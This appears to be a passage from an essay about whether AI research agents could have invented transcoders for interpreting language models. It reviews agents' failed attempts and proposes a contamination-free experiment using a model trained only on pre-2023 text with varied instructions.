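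Both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, so the agents failed despite having plausible ideas. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and then defended weaker claims. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. This evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

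Some people also gave up on transcoders early, and the idea survived because others trained the same network within months and saw a different use for it. An idea could survive the same way among a group of AI agents, but only if they didn't all abandon it for the same reason.

### A test that would come closer

None of these studies tests whether an AI could have invented transcoders from what was known before they were introduced. Current models' training data almost certainly includes text about transcoders, so asking one to invent them would mostly test its recall. A fair test needs a capable model trained only on text from before late 2023, or one whose developers have removed every trace of the idea from its training data. Both are hard to get, because models from that time are weak by current standards and filtering would have to catch papers, code and forum posts, including those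 that use other names such as "MLP stretchers".

With such a model, one could provide the SAE research of the time, working code and GPT2-small, and then vary the instructions over many runs:

1. Improve SAEs on the usual scores.
2. Explain how features before an MLP layer produce the features after it.
3. Do the same, with connections that stay fixed across prompts.
4. Do the same, with the design grid as a list of options.

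If the agent regularly produced transcoders under the first instruction, ordinary SAE engineering would have been enough to find them. If it produced them only from the third instruction onwards, the hard part was knowing what to ask for. To succeed, the agent should have to train the network, recognise that it makes circuits easier to trace, and demonstrate this on an example. Training the network alone shouldn't count, since Marks and Mueller did that. Dunefsky and colleagues could grade the results, as the original authors did for Kirgis and colleagues, alongside experts who don't know which instruction each run received.

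Researchers could test the mechanical search today, because a program that only lists cells can't have memorized the answer. They could train the design in each cell on a small model with a known circuit, then check which design ranks highest on each candidate score. The Boolean toy model already gives part of the result, because neither reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty would favor the more faithful per-layer transcoders there. Only a comparison with the true circuit would, and no one knows the true circuit of a large language model.
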